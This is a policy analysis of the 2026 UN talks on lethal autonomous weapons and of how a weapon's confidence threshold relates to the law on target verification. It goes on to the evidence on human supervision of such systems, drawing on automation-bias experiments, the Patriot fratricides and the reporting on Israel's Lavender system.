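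It did not survive the revised draft that In den Bosch circulated on 3 September, the day before the session was due to close. In the United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he acknowledged that some delegations did not see certain terms as agreed terms of humanitarian law or as having a shared meaning. He kept the terms, with added clarification, because many other delegations valued them. He was probably referring to this paragraph of the draft. He also softened a nearby duty. Since nobody can guarantee that a person understands a weapon, the draft now required only that the weapon's use and effects *can* be understood.

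Switzerland warned that day that the draft was already the minimum and that further deletions could upset its balance. Negotiators then met in private for most of Friday and into the night. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version removes the references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethics, and design and development. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions.

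The United States took part in this although the Pentagon's own principles require AI to be traceable and reliable. A state can adopt a policy for its own forces and still refuse to let an international text define the policy's terms, since it can interpret or withdraw its own policy whenever it likes. The objection that In den Bosch described also has some merit, because NATO, the Pentagon and an accident investigator can mean different things by "traceability". Drafters could have met the objection by defining the word, but they deleted it and avoided the argument.

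Versions of the chair's text up to December 2025 limited targets to objects that are military by nature. The July draft dropped this limit, and the ICRC asked for it again in August. Without it, states may use the same kind of threshold on vehicles whose status depends on who is inside them.

At the preparatory meeting, according to the United Nations transcript, France listed subjects that the group still had to discuss, including legal reviews of modified systems, limits on a system's ability to alter its own mission parameters, the technical details of testing, and how to make accountability work in practice. The United States also named the review of modifications as unfinished. So the group has not settled whether a weapon may lower its own threshold during a mission, or whether a commander who lowers it needs a new legal review. Türkiye's statement on the last afternoon referred to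 a paragraph on mission parameters "previously authorized by a human being", which suggests that negotiators dropped something on this subject within hours of the end.

### How far the agreed text commits anyone

Türkiye consented to the elements, but its delegate said, according to the United Nations transcript, that they create no new legal obligations. The delegate also said that the references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing humanitarian law and should not be read as requiring constant direct human control. Türkiye understands "must" in the text to restate duties that each state already has. It is not a party to Additional Protocol I, which contains the articles on doubt and verification, so in its view it has fewer of these duties than most NATO members.

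Türkiye also denied that the report requires anyone to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. A state could still hand over a model for outsiders to rerun, but the reservation makes the elements a poor basis for demanding that it do so.

Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control, while the United States called the paragraphs explaining those concepts a critical advance. Both can be right, because the text goes further than the guiding principles states agreed in 2019 but not as far as the July draft. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. EJIL:Talk!'s legal commentary on the definition, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), has the subtitle "Consensus Without Agreement?", a reasonable question about the control paragraphs too.

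### Reasons for and against a binding treaty

Russia argues that humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that nobody has given a convincing reason for further prohibitions. It agrees that humans must control these weapons, but wants each state to choose the form of control. It also claims that autonomous weapons have large advantages that could reduce the harm done in war. Defenders of these weapons hope for this benefit, but Russia presents it as established.

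India fears that rules written now will not keep pace with the technology, and could hinder legitimate research or stigmatise the technology as a whole. It adds that states face different threats, and it would prefer more time for discussion, including exchanges about how each state applies the agreed elements at home. The United States made a similar proposal at the preparatory meeting, suggesting specialist subgroups, more sessions each year and voluntary exchanges of national practice. In such exchanges, governments might compare for the first time how they test and set thresholds. But each government would decide what to reveal, and it has good military reasons to keep a threshold secret, since an enemy who knew it could design camouflage that keeps the system's confidence just below it.

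Austria wants a treaty because it fears a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations". For example, two armies might use the same drone with different confidence thresholds, one at 0.80 and the other at 0.95, each believing that its own reading of existing law allows it. Austria and South Africa also argue that after more than ten years of talks, another mandate to deliberate would settle nothing. Panama doubted that a group without a mandate to negotiate was worth its cost, and suggested cutting its meetings to five days if states only renewed the old arrangement. Switzerland wants a binding instrument but would accept a mixture of binding rules and political commitments.

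The ICRC's further reason concerns use outside war. If manufacturers build autonomous weapons that target people, police and security forces may acquire them, and human rights law permits force only as a last resort and when absolutely necessary. Existing humanitarian law does not cover use outside war. According to United Nations records, Panama argued in the September debate on the text's scope for wording that went beyond humanitarian law, after Chile had pointed to human rights law. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version covers only humanitarian law.

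Russia is right that the law on distinguishing civilians from soldiers already binds anyone who uses an autonomous weapon, but relying on that law alone leaves thresholds and records to each ministry. A treaty built on the September elements could require states to choose the threshold deliberately, test it under stated conditions and save what the system did, though it would not set the threshold itself. It could also entitle other states to ask whether a party had met these duties. The elements would need additions to do this, and negotiators cut the wording that would have helped most.

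### The November 2026 conference

Support for a treaty grew quickly. In early September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, 70 of them parties to the convention, a majority of its members. Halfway through the review conference in November, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. In October, 163 states had backed a resolution in a committee of the UN General Assembly calling for the negotiation of an instrument, according to an ICRC statement quoted by the Turkish outlet Anews.

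Under the consensus rule, these majorities could not decide the matter. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules, according to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" in the group's new mandate, so the conference agreed on "develop". The experts now have two years, until late 2028, to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol to the convention.

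Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Secretary-General had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down, and the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

Decisions about thresholds will therefore stay with national ministries and their suppliers until 2028 at the earliest. According to the UNODA page's description of a briefing by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, procurement is the phase in which buyers specify how people and machines will interact and carry out legal reviews and assurance. A ministry that wants a log of every score, or a threshold lock that only a commander can open, would do well to require it in the contract, because adding it after delivery may mean rebuilding and retesting the system.

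The table compares what the rules require. It does not show whether armed forces carry out these duties. "Not established" marks points that the public accounts of a text do not settle.

| Rule | Sets a numerical threshold? | Names who may change it? | Requires logs of attacks? | Fixes how long to keep them? | Gives outsiders access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023 text) | No | No; senior officials approve most autonomous weapons as a whole | No express duty; technology and data sources must be auditable | No | No; separate laws require reports to Congress |
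| Pentagon "traceable" principle (2020) | No | No | No; covers methods, data sources and design documents | No | No; refers to relevant personnel |
| NATO principle (2021) | No | No | No; calls for review procedures | No | No; checks at NATO or national level |
| UK JSP 936 (2024) | No | Not established; senior officers are responsible for AI | Not established | Not established | Not established |
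| Political Declaration (2023) | No | No | No; documentation must be auditable | No | No; refers to defence personnel |
| UN expert group's elements (September 2026) | None reported | Not established; review of modifications left for later talks | Not established; references to traceability removed | Not established | Not established; Türkiye rejects any duty to share source code or training data |

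## Can a confidence score settle legal doubt about a target?

States have not agreed on a threshold, so each ministry has to work out what confidence score, if any, would satisfy existing law. Additional Protocol I protects people and civilian objects when their status is in doubt, and requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. Even in a perfectly calibrated system, a score of 0.95 leaves a one in twenty chance that the identification is wrong. Lawyers disagree about whether that counts as doubt, and about whether the question can be settled with a number at all.

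### How much doubt is too much

The delegates who negotiated the protocol in the 1970s argued about doubt over a target's status but never set a threshold for it. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) describes two proposals that the delegates rejected. Australia wanted attackers to presume that a person was a civilian until his status was clear. Belgium and Britain would have ended the presumption once there were reasonable grounds to think he was about to commit a hostile act.

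On the strictest reading, given in the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the protocol, even slight doubt obliges the planners of an attack to call for more information. A confidence threshold that met this standard would have to be 1, a score that no well-calibrated system gives. Sari reports that lawyers widely reject this reading as unrealistic because intelligence in war is rarely complete. Schmitt and Schauss add that armed forces have always attacked some targets despite doubt.

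Britain's military manual gives a person the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is still "substantial" after the commander has assessed the available information. This rule does not override the commander's duty to protect his own troops, so the same doubt might rule out an attack in a quiet valley but not during an ambush. Norway's manual permits an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, which means a probability above 0.5. Under the cost rule, that threshold implies that a wrongful attack is no worse than a missed target.

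Other lawyers ask what a reasonable commander would do. A group of experts on air and missile warfare concluded that an attacker must hold fire if the doubt would lead a reasonable attacker in similar circumstances to do so. In the appeal of the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić, international judges similarly asked whether the attacker could reasonably have believed, on the information available, that an object was contributing to military action. A commander who relied on a score of 0.95 would have to show good reason to trust it.

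Schmitt and Schauss, who have both taught at the US Naval War College, think the certainty required varies with the situation, so it is a mistake to look for a single threshold. They express their approach in formulas, but warn against using these to calculate decisions and decline to name a figure. Sari also thinks the standard should vary, depending on the military advantage at stake and the risk posed by a mistake.

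The law professor Adil Haque, whose 2012 article Schmitt and Schauss summarise, argues that the certainty required for an attack varies but has a minimum. The attacker must at least reasonably believe that the person is a combatant. The evidence must clearly favour that conclusion, and there must be enough reliable evidence to justify any belief. Above this minimum, the certainty required depends on the risks of killing a civilian and of sparing a real enemy. A reasonable belief might justify attacking a suspected insurgent leader if there is no time to learn more. Attacking someone who seems to do minor clerical work for the group might require near-certainty.

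Haque's minimum makes his standard safer than the cost rule alone. If missing a target were 99 times as bad as a wrongful attack, the cost rule would permit an attack on anything with more than a 1 per cent chance of being a lawful target. His minimum also shows that a score expresses how far the evidence favours a label such as "tank", but not how much evidence there is. Software might score one vehicle 0.95 from a single blurred frame and another 0.95 after twenty minutes of clear video.

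Geoffrey Corn, another law professor whom Schmitt and Schauss discuss, borrows standards from American constitutional law. He would require reasonable suspicion for ordinary military personnel and equipment, probable cause for objects that civilians normally use, and a preponderance of the evidence for civilians who seem to be taking part in the fighting. Attacks on unconventional targets far from active hostilities would require clear and convincing proof. A preponderance means only that something is more likely than not, so Corn's scheme could allow an attack on a person with a nearly even chance of being an uninvolved civilian.

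Armed forces and governments also set standards through policy. American troops in Afghanistan and Iraq needed "positive identification", defined as reasonable certainty that a target was legitimate. In 2013 the White House required "near certainty" about both the target and the absence of harm to non-combatants for counter-terrorism strikes away from active battlefields. Schmitt and Schauss stress that such policies can be stricter than the law. An officer who fails to meet a policy standard may have disobeyed orders without breaking the laws of war, and a later government can relax the standard. France and Spain use "reasonable certainty" in their manuals on the law itself, so the line between law and policy is less clear there. No official score exists for any of these phrases, so a ministry that translates "near certainty" as 0.99 has made its own choice and must be able to defend it.

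A score also cannot show whether the attacker did everything feasible to verify the target. Suppose one drone gives a vehicle a score of 0.95 and a second could take a closer look within two minutes. If nothing is urgent, the commander should wait for the closer look. If the vehicle is already firing on his troops, he may not have to. The law requires different things of him in these two cases, even though the score is the same.

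### The four parts of verification

Sari divides the duty to verify a target into four parts. The attacker must gather information about the possible target and its surroundings, then assess how reliable that information is. A photograph may be a week old, for example, or the enemy may have planted a false report. The attacker must also decide whether the law permits an attack on the target, which Sari calls legal characterisation. Finally, the attacker must confirm that the person or object about to be hit is the one already assessed, which Sari calls individuation.

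Each target must be assessed individually because the duty concerns a particular target and not a category. Even if everyone agrees that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets, the object on the road may be a lorry. In the appeal of the Bosnian Serb commander Dragomir Milošević, the judges refused to treat attacks as lawful merely because of the kind of area in which they took place, and required a case-by-case assessment of who or what had been attacked.

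Sari then examines two ways people and machines might share the four parts. The first is modelled on the Harpy, an Israeli radar-hunting weapon, which compares each radar signal with a library of known air-defence systems. It dives at a match but breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. People have decided beforehand that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets and have set how close a match must be. The weapon finds the individual radar using the same signal that defines the category, so little further interpretation is needed.

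The second configuration is modelled on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb made by the Israeli company Rafael. The bomb uses a camera and software trained to recognise a type of target. In normal use, the pilot assigns a target to each bomb. Sari imagines a more independent version that searches an area for both air-defence vehicles and self-propelled guns, ranks what it finds, divides the attack among the targets and tracks them until impact. This version leaves more of the verification to the machine, because a learned pattern of pixels is a less direct sign of a lawful target than a hostile radar signal.

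| Part of verification | Harpy model | Extended SPICE-250 model | What a threshold can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People supply the signal library; the weapon listens for signals | People supply target profiles; the weapon searches with its camera | Trigger another look after a low score, if the designers provided for one |
| Assessing reliability | The weapon measures how well a signal matches | The weapon measures how well an image matches | Reject weak matches, but not confident errors |
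| Legal characterisation | People decide before launch | People decide before launch | Nothing by itself |
| Individuation | The weapon picks out a radar by its signal | The weapon picks out a vehicle by learned features and tracks it | Decide whether this object matches well enough to attack |

A threshold is most useful for individuation, if people have already decided correctly what a match means in law. It is least useful for legal characterisation. Schmitt and Schauss give the example of a remote bridge that some enemy troops will cross. Software could identify the bridge with 99 per cent confidence, while nobody knows whether destroying it would bring the definite military advantage that the law requires. More generally, the ICRC says that decisions about who is a combatant and what is a military objective "resist being entirely reduced to a quantitative formula".

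Sari believes that a threshold can implement the treaty's rule on doubt. A weapon that holds fire whenever its confidence score is too low does not treat the object as a military objective, which is what the rule requires. Whether the threshold is high enough depends on what a reasonable commander would accept. This argument is persuasive when the score reflects how much doubt there is. But if the software gives a bus under unfamiliar netting a score of 0.97, a threshold of 0.95 will not stop the attack, even though anyone who knew how the software had been tested would have serious doubts.

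Sari also sees a danger in weapons that learn. If a weapon could adjust its own target profile or threshold, it would no longer merely apply a legal classification that people had made. Rafael describes the SPICE-250 as learning a target's characteristics before the strike, so the problem would arise only if the bomb kept learning after release.

### Before launch or after it

The ICRC and Sari disagree about when an attacker must complete this verification. The ICRC wants commanders to judge every possible strike when they activate the weapon, because the law requires human judgement and the weapon then chooses its targets without human input. It supports this with the treaty rules on mines, which apply several duties associated with attacks when someone lays the mine, not when a victim sets it off. The commander's judgement must also allow for reasonably foreseeable changes before a strike.

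Sari replies that nobody can fully verify a target before it has been found. A commander launching a Harpy-type weapon can decide that hostile radars are lawful targets but cannot confirm that a particular signal comes from one. The duty to verify therefore continues after launch, and the weapon has to perform part of it. If people had to perform every part, Sari argues, no autonomous weapon could be lawful. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but neither the ICRC nor most states do. Sari also thinks that the ICRC's distinction between technical tasks and legal decisions fails, because matching a signal to a profile is both a technical task and part of what the law requires.

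The ICRC's position is easiest to defend where one judgement can cover every possible target. Suppose a commander has good evidence that, for the next hour, any ship emitting a certain radar signal in a particular stretch of sea will be an enemy warship. He does not need to know which ship the weapon will find, because the judgement applies to all of them. The weapon still has to recognise the signal correctly, but the ICRC could call this a technical task. On a road that carries both tanks and buses, no single judgement can cover every vehicle, so something has to check each one when it appears.

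In that second situation, the ICRC's view is that a commander who cannot rule out unlawful strikes in advance should not launch, whereas Sari's view allows a launch if the weapon can carry out the remaining checks well enough. Sari's approach therefore relies much more on the threshold, which makes good testing more important.

Sari thinks the law limits what armed forces may delegate to machines. If people could feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine, other things being equal, the duty to do everything feasible requires them to take part. But if involving them would take so long that the military advantage almost disappeared, he thinks the law would allow a sufficiently capable system to perform all four parts.

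The disagreement also affects the rule against excessive civilian harm. Sari argues that nobody can compare the expected harm with the military advantage until there is a specific target in a specific place. He sees three ways to deal with this. The weapon could send information back to a person, which would slow the attack. It could make the comparison itself, which he says current AI cannot do adequately. Or it could break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which would make it much less useful.

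A weapon would need a second threshold for calling off an attack, and a cautious armed force would set it low. The weapon might need 95 per cent confidence that an object is a tank before attacking it, but call off the attack if there is even a 5 per cent chance that someone is standing beside it. If the force sets a threshold only for the target's identity, the weapon could identify a tank with a perfect score and still endanger people nearby.

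### The same score in two places

Critics of automated identification can object that an error rate describes a large group of past cases, while the legal test applies to the particular target the attacker faces. In a hypothetical example, two drones each identify a vehicle as a tank with a confidence score of 0.95.

The first drone is flying in the conditions its testers used, with the same camera, similar roads and a similar share of military vehicles. In those tests, 950 of 1,000 vehicles that scored about 0.95 were tanks. The second drone runs the same software, but its testers flew it over open country in summer. It is now over a snow-covered town, where nobody knows how often a score of 0.95 is correct.

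The objection is decisive against the second drone because its score is not even a reliable average. Confidence can far exceed accuracy, as in the US Air Force program that reported 90 per cent confidence and was right about a quarter of the time. A commander who knew that the conditions were new could not reasonably treat the score as a probability. If he did not know, an inquiry would have to ask whether he should have known.

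The first drone's average is accurate, but it can still mislead about a particular vehicle. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 vehicles in the test had stopped beside a bus shelter, and only 10 of those were tanks. The software ignores bus shelters, so it gave these vehicles the same 0.95 score as the rest. The probability that a vehicle is a tank is 25 per cent for those beside a shelter and about 98 per cent for the other 960. A commander who can see the shelter has information that the score leaves out, and the duty to verify requires him to use it.

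The same score can also rest on very different amounts of evidence about the vehicle itself. A probability of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1. If nine in ten vehicles on a road near the front are military, the odds are already 9 to 1 before the drone takes an image, so the image needs only to roughly double them. On a road where 20 vehicles in 1,000 are military, the image must multiply the odds by about 930. If engineers have corrected the scores for both roads, both vehicles may have a 95 per cent chance of being military, but on the first road most of that confidence comes from the location. Relying on location in this way is uncomfortably close to the reasoning that the judges rejected in the Milošević appeal. An armed force could address this by setting a minimum for the evidence from the target itself, separate from the threshold for the overall probability.

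Human certainty rests on generalisations too. A soldier recognises a tank by its tracks, turret and gun because things that looked like that in the past were tanks. NATO doctrine, as Sari quotes it, describes positive identification as recognition based on "observation and analysis of target characteristics". In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), the law professor Charles Trumbull argues that the law does not demand absolute certainty from anyone, and that circumstances can also change between the launch of an ordinary long-range missile and its impact.

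This answers the claim that a judgement based on past cases can never be good enough for an attack, but human and software judgement still differ. A soldier who sees children's faces at the windows can change his mind even if nobody told him to look for them, whereas software can respond only to what its sensors record and its model has learned to use. But nobody has measured how often the soldier is right when he feels 95 per cent sure. The first drone's score is better evidence than an untested human impression if both rely on the same features, but weaker than the judgement of a person who has the score and can also see the bus shelter.

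### Choosing the number

A single confidence threshold works better as a minimum, which commanders may raise but not lower, than as a fixed rule for every mission. A fixed rule would be the simplest policy. Everyone would know the number, and no unit could lower it to produce more targets. But a score of 0.95 does not mean the same thing in a snow-covered town as on the road where testers measured it, and most of the legal readings make the required certainty depend on the circumstances. If the scores are calibrated, a threshold used as a minimum would correspond roughly to the first half of Haque's minimum.

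A commander could set a separate threshold for each mission, based on what is at stake and how many civilians are likely to be there. This fits the legal standard better than a single fixed threshold, because the standard varies with the circumstances. But the commander might lower the threshold when he badly wants a target, or fail to raise it when the mission moves from open country into a village.

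The third option is to approve a number together with the conditions in which it applies. Trumbull's article for the Lieber Institute shows why the conditions matter with a hypothetical drone that recognises 99 per cent of armoured vehicles but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. If there were enough of these drones to attack everything they identified, in an area with 10 armoured vehicles and 50 school buses they would hit about 10 armoured vehicles and 5 buses, so only two-thirds of their attacks would be correct. At night, with only one bus still on the road, the same software with the same threshold would be correct in about 99 per cent of attacks.

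Trumbull would fly the drone at night, keep it at least 500 feet from schools and use a smaller warhead in towns. These limits reduce the danger to children more reliably than they protect school buses, because a driver may park a bus at home, and even an empty one is a civilian object. The limits also work only if the designers gave operators the means to set them.

An approval of this kind might permit attacks on self-propelled guns that score at least 0.95, in one valley, between midnight and 4 a.m., in clear weather, and only if the weapon detects nobody nearby. The threshold sets how well an object must match the profile, while the other conditions give the commander grounds to believe that a match in that place and at that time is a lawful target. These conditions also make it possible to check whether the tests were relevant.

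The ICRC wants similar limits on the type of target, the area, the duration and the scale of an operation. Sari's analysis also supports limits, because the weapon can be relied on only for checks it can perform. The type of target matters most, because a self-propelled gun will still be a military objective an hour after launch, while a lorry or a soldier may no longer be a lawful target.

With decision-support software, the same conditions would determine which candidates reach an officer and what their scores mean. To complete the verification, the officer who approves the attack would still have to consider whatever else he can feasibly find out about the target. An autonomous weapon has no such officer, so it must itself detect when the weather has changed or it has left the valley, and then hold fire. If it cannot detect such a change, either someone with the power to stop the attack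 has to watch for it, or the mission has to be short enough that the change is unlikely.

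## Can people supervise a threshold in practice?

An armed force can approve a confidence threshold and the conditions for using it, but someone then has to supervise its use. Supervision can mean approving individual identifications, watching a running system and stepping in when something looks wrong, or noticing that the threshold itself lets through too many mistakes. Psychologists have tested how people approve identifications, mostly on civilians. Most of what is known about how people watch automatic weapons comes from accidents. Hardly any research covers how people detect a bad threshold. The fullest public account of a bad threshold in wartime comes from anonymous Israeli officers, and the Israeli army disputes their account.

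### Approving a single identification

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people would stand by their own judgement in a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight grey pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, half marked as containing enemies and half civilians. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and they had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot gave its opinion, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot warned them that it could be wrong, but nobody told them that its opinions were random.

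| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Correct before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Identifications reversed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions about firing reversed after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

In the online experiment, people were right less than half the time after the robot contradicted them. Their initial answers were right about two-thirds of the time and the robot's contradictions were random, so people who changed their answer to match the robot's usually replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

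Participants who gave way to the robot had started out less sure of themselves, at about 50 on a scale of 100, than those who held firm, at about 66. In the online experiment, they also rated the robot as better at the task than they were. Following it would have made sense if that had been true, but they couldn't check, because nobody told them which of their answers were correct. Officers who never learn who died in a strike also can't check whether a system's judgment is better than their own.

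Holbrook and colleagues emphasize that their task does not resemble military procedure and was not particularly stressful. Real targeting software is also better than random, so some deference to it improves results. The experiments show that people readily follow an adviser whose quality they cannot judge, but not how often a trained officer would approve a false target.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied a much larger group of adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side. They then received advice, right or wrong at random, from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Some heard that the adviser had been tested extensively, while others heard that testing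 was still under way.

People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. This pattern suggests that a short introductory course on AI could make an officer a worse supervisor than no course would. However, only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, so there is little data on the people who knew most.

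Horowitz and Kahn considered the public a reasonable stand-in for the junior personnel who would identify aircraft in a real crisis. For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers less often. The rates for cadets and the public are 14 and 23 per cent in the summary tables, but 6.5 and 11.6 per cent in the text. In both cases, the cadets' rate is roughly three-fifths of the public's.

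The cadets also paid attention to how well tested their adviser was. They switched in 8.5 per cent of cases when they heard testing had been extensive and in 4.6 per cent when it was unfinished. For the public, the figures were nearly the same, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the cadets' better judgement, though they say they cannot prove it.

Skill at the task is at least as plausible an explanation. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified only 52 per cent, barely better than guessing between two answers. People who can do a task have less reason to abandon their answers, as Holbrook's more confident participants also showed. The two surveys were also three years apart, and ChatGPT was released between them. Switching was not always a mistake, since the advice was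 sometimes right.

The differences between cadets and civilians weaken the case for studying civilians in place of trained crews. Experiments on lay people are good evidence that deference exists and grows with uncertainty, but they don't reliably show how common it is in a targeting cell. Trained crews are more skilled than survey participants, but they also face fatigue, orders and pressure from superiors, which these experiments did not include. Officers who review software proposals also usually see the machine's answer before forming their own, whereas participants in all these experiments gave their own answer first.

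None of the experiments displayed a confidence score. The closest recent evidence comes from medicine. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that in breast cancer care, low AI confidence made users trust and agree with the system less and take longer to reach a diagnosis. It also cites earlier research in which pilots who saw live updates of a system's confidence were less likely to follow it blindly.

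A designer would want officers to be more careful when the confidence score is low, but displaying scores helps only if errors tend to have low ones. An officer who relaxes at a score of 0.97 will be least careful with high-scoring errors. In a system with a single threshold, officers also see only the candidates that passed it, so they never see the low scores that would prompt caution.

Some people are already wary of machine advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, none of the participants advised by a robot described following it blindly, and several wrote that a computer has no morals. But these are self-reports, and someone can distrust a machine's ethics while trusting it to identify a target. Distrust can also lead to deaths, as when the crew of the *Vincennes* disregarded correct data from their ship's computers. An army that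 trained its officers only to doubt the software would therefore replace one kind of error with another.

### Watching a system as it runs

The crew of an automatic weapon may have nothing to do for days and then have seconds to react. They can act on a false alarm, or fail to act because the system raised no alarm. Supervisors also have little reason to keep checking a very reliable system. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

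A less reliable system can be more dangerous even if its supervisor catches a larger share of its errors. Suppose software is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and an alert supervisor catches half the errors, leaving 5 per cent. Better software is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, and its bored supervisor catches only one error in ten, leaving 1.8 per cent. The second arrangement makes fewer mistakes almost entirely because of the software, so an armed force would be wrong to describe the supervisor as its main safeguard.

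The best-known wartime failures of this kind involved the Patriot air-defence system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in March, and the second was a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq in early April.

Patriot's computer classified objects partly by how they moved. Its criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, were broad because they covered many types of missile from around the world. As the Tornado descended towards its airfield, its flight path met these criteria. The battery's crew saw the symbol for an incoming anti-radiation missile, in effect aimed at them. They sent an electronic query to the aircraft's identification equipment and received no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and their rules allowed them to fire in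 self-defence.

The British board of inquiry, which reported in 2004, concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the threat Iraq actually posed. It also faulted the rules for firing and the crew's training, which had focused on recognising typical threats rather than spotting false alarms. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the friendly aircraft around them. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

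In the second incident, the system mistook the Navy jet for a ballistic missile. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and reported in 2005 that the system's operating procedures were largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require new software, displays and training. It also noted the large number of friendly flights and Patriot batteries, which gave even a very unlikely failure many chances to happen.

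Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid and was made worse by a habit of relying on automatic settings. The Tornado case shows that a human decision to fire is not sufficient supervision by itself. The crew made that decision, but the symbol on the screen and the silence from the aircraft both supported the computer's answer, and the crew had no independent picture of the sky to check it against. People far from the battery had defined the target profile too broadly long before that night, and the crew could hardly have discovered this in one minute.

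More time and a working link to headquarters would have helped. Human supervision of an autonomous weapon ends at launch if the weapon flies without a data link.

### Noticing that the threshold is wrong

A bad threshold is harder to detect than a bad identification, because it shows only in the error rate across many identifications. An officer who approves 50 candidates a day cannot tell whether 5 or 15 of them are mistakes unless someone later finds out what they were. Yet *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, by the London defence institute RUSI, argues that human involvement may matter most in choosing the threshold, since a low one could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate.

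In a civilian experiment, the same threshold referred very different shares of cases to a person depending on the model's instructions and output format. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had the language model GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 topics, using eight versions of the instructions and format. Accuracy varied little across the versions, from 68.2 to 70.3 per cent. A rule that sent every answer scoring below 0.99 to a person would have referred 0.9 per cent of answers in one version and 41 per cent in another. The scores were not calibrated, and in some versions they came from a point before the model's final answer, which probably accounts for part of the spread. Even so, a manager who watched only the accuracy figure and the threshold would have seen almost no difference between a version that referred about 10 cases and one that referred nearly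 500.

### Lavender

The most detailed public account of people supervising a threshold in wartime is *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation of Israeli targeting in Gaza published by the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister site Local Call. It is based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war. They described Lavender as decision-support software that proposed people as targets.

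According to the officers, Lavender gave almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants. It had learned the characteristics of known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it measured how closely everyone else resembled those members. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, gives as examples of such characteristics sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months. Anyone with a high enough rating became a potential target.

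About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They found it 90 per cent accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists, the sources said, without asking why the software had picked someone or looking at the underlying intelligence.

One senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said he spent 20 seconds on each junior suspect and checked only that the person was a man, for instance by listening to a voice. The reasoning was that the armed wings have no women, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. This check would catch a militant's phone that had passed to his wife, but not one passed to his brother or son. B. said the second kind of error was the most common.

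B. also said that commanders constantly pressed for more targets, and that on days with too few, "we attacked at a lower threshold". The number of potential targets changed with the threshold and peaked at 37,000. When the definition of a Hamas operative widened, the software began to identify police officers and civil defence workers as targets. Another source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said that the training data already included civil defence workers. A third said he had added about 1,200 people on his own initiative to a system that tracked when suspects were at home, because the number of attacks had fallen.

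The Israeli military rejects much of this. Its statement, which The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces may attack. The military says it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition. The statement does not mention the sample check or the threshold.

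The two accounts of human review can both be true, because the military describes what its directives require and the officers describe what they did. But the accounts directly conflict on what the software was. In a 2023 lecture that +972 quotes, an officer who headed Unit 8200's AI centre described a system that rated people by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, and added that people make the decisions. The quoted passages do not name Lavender, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that the military has no such software.

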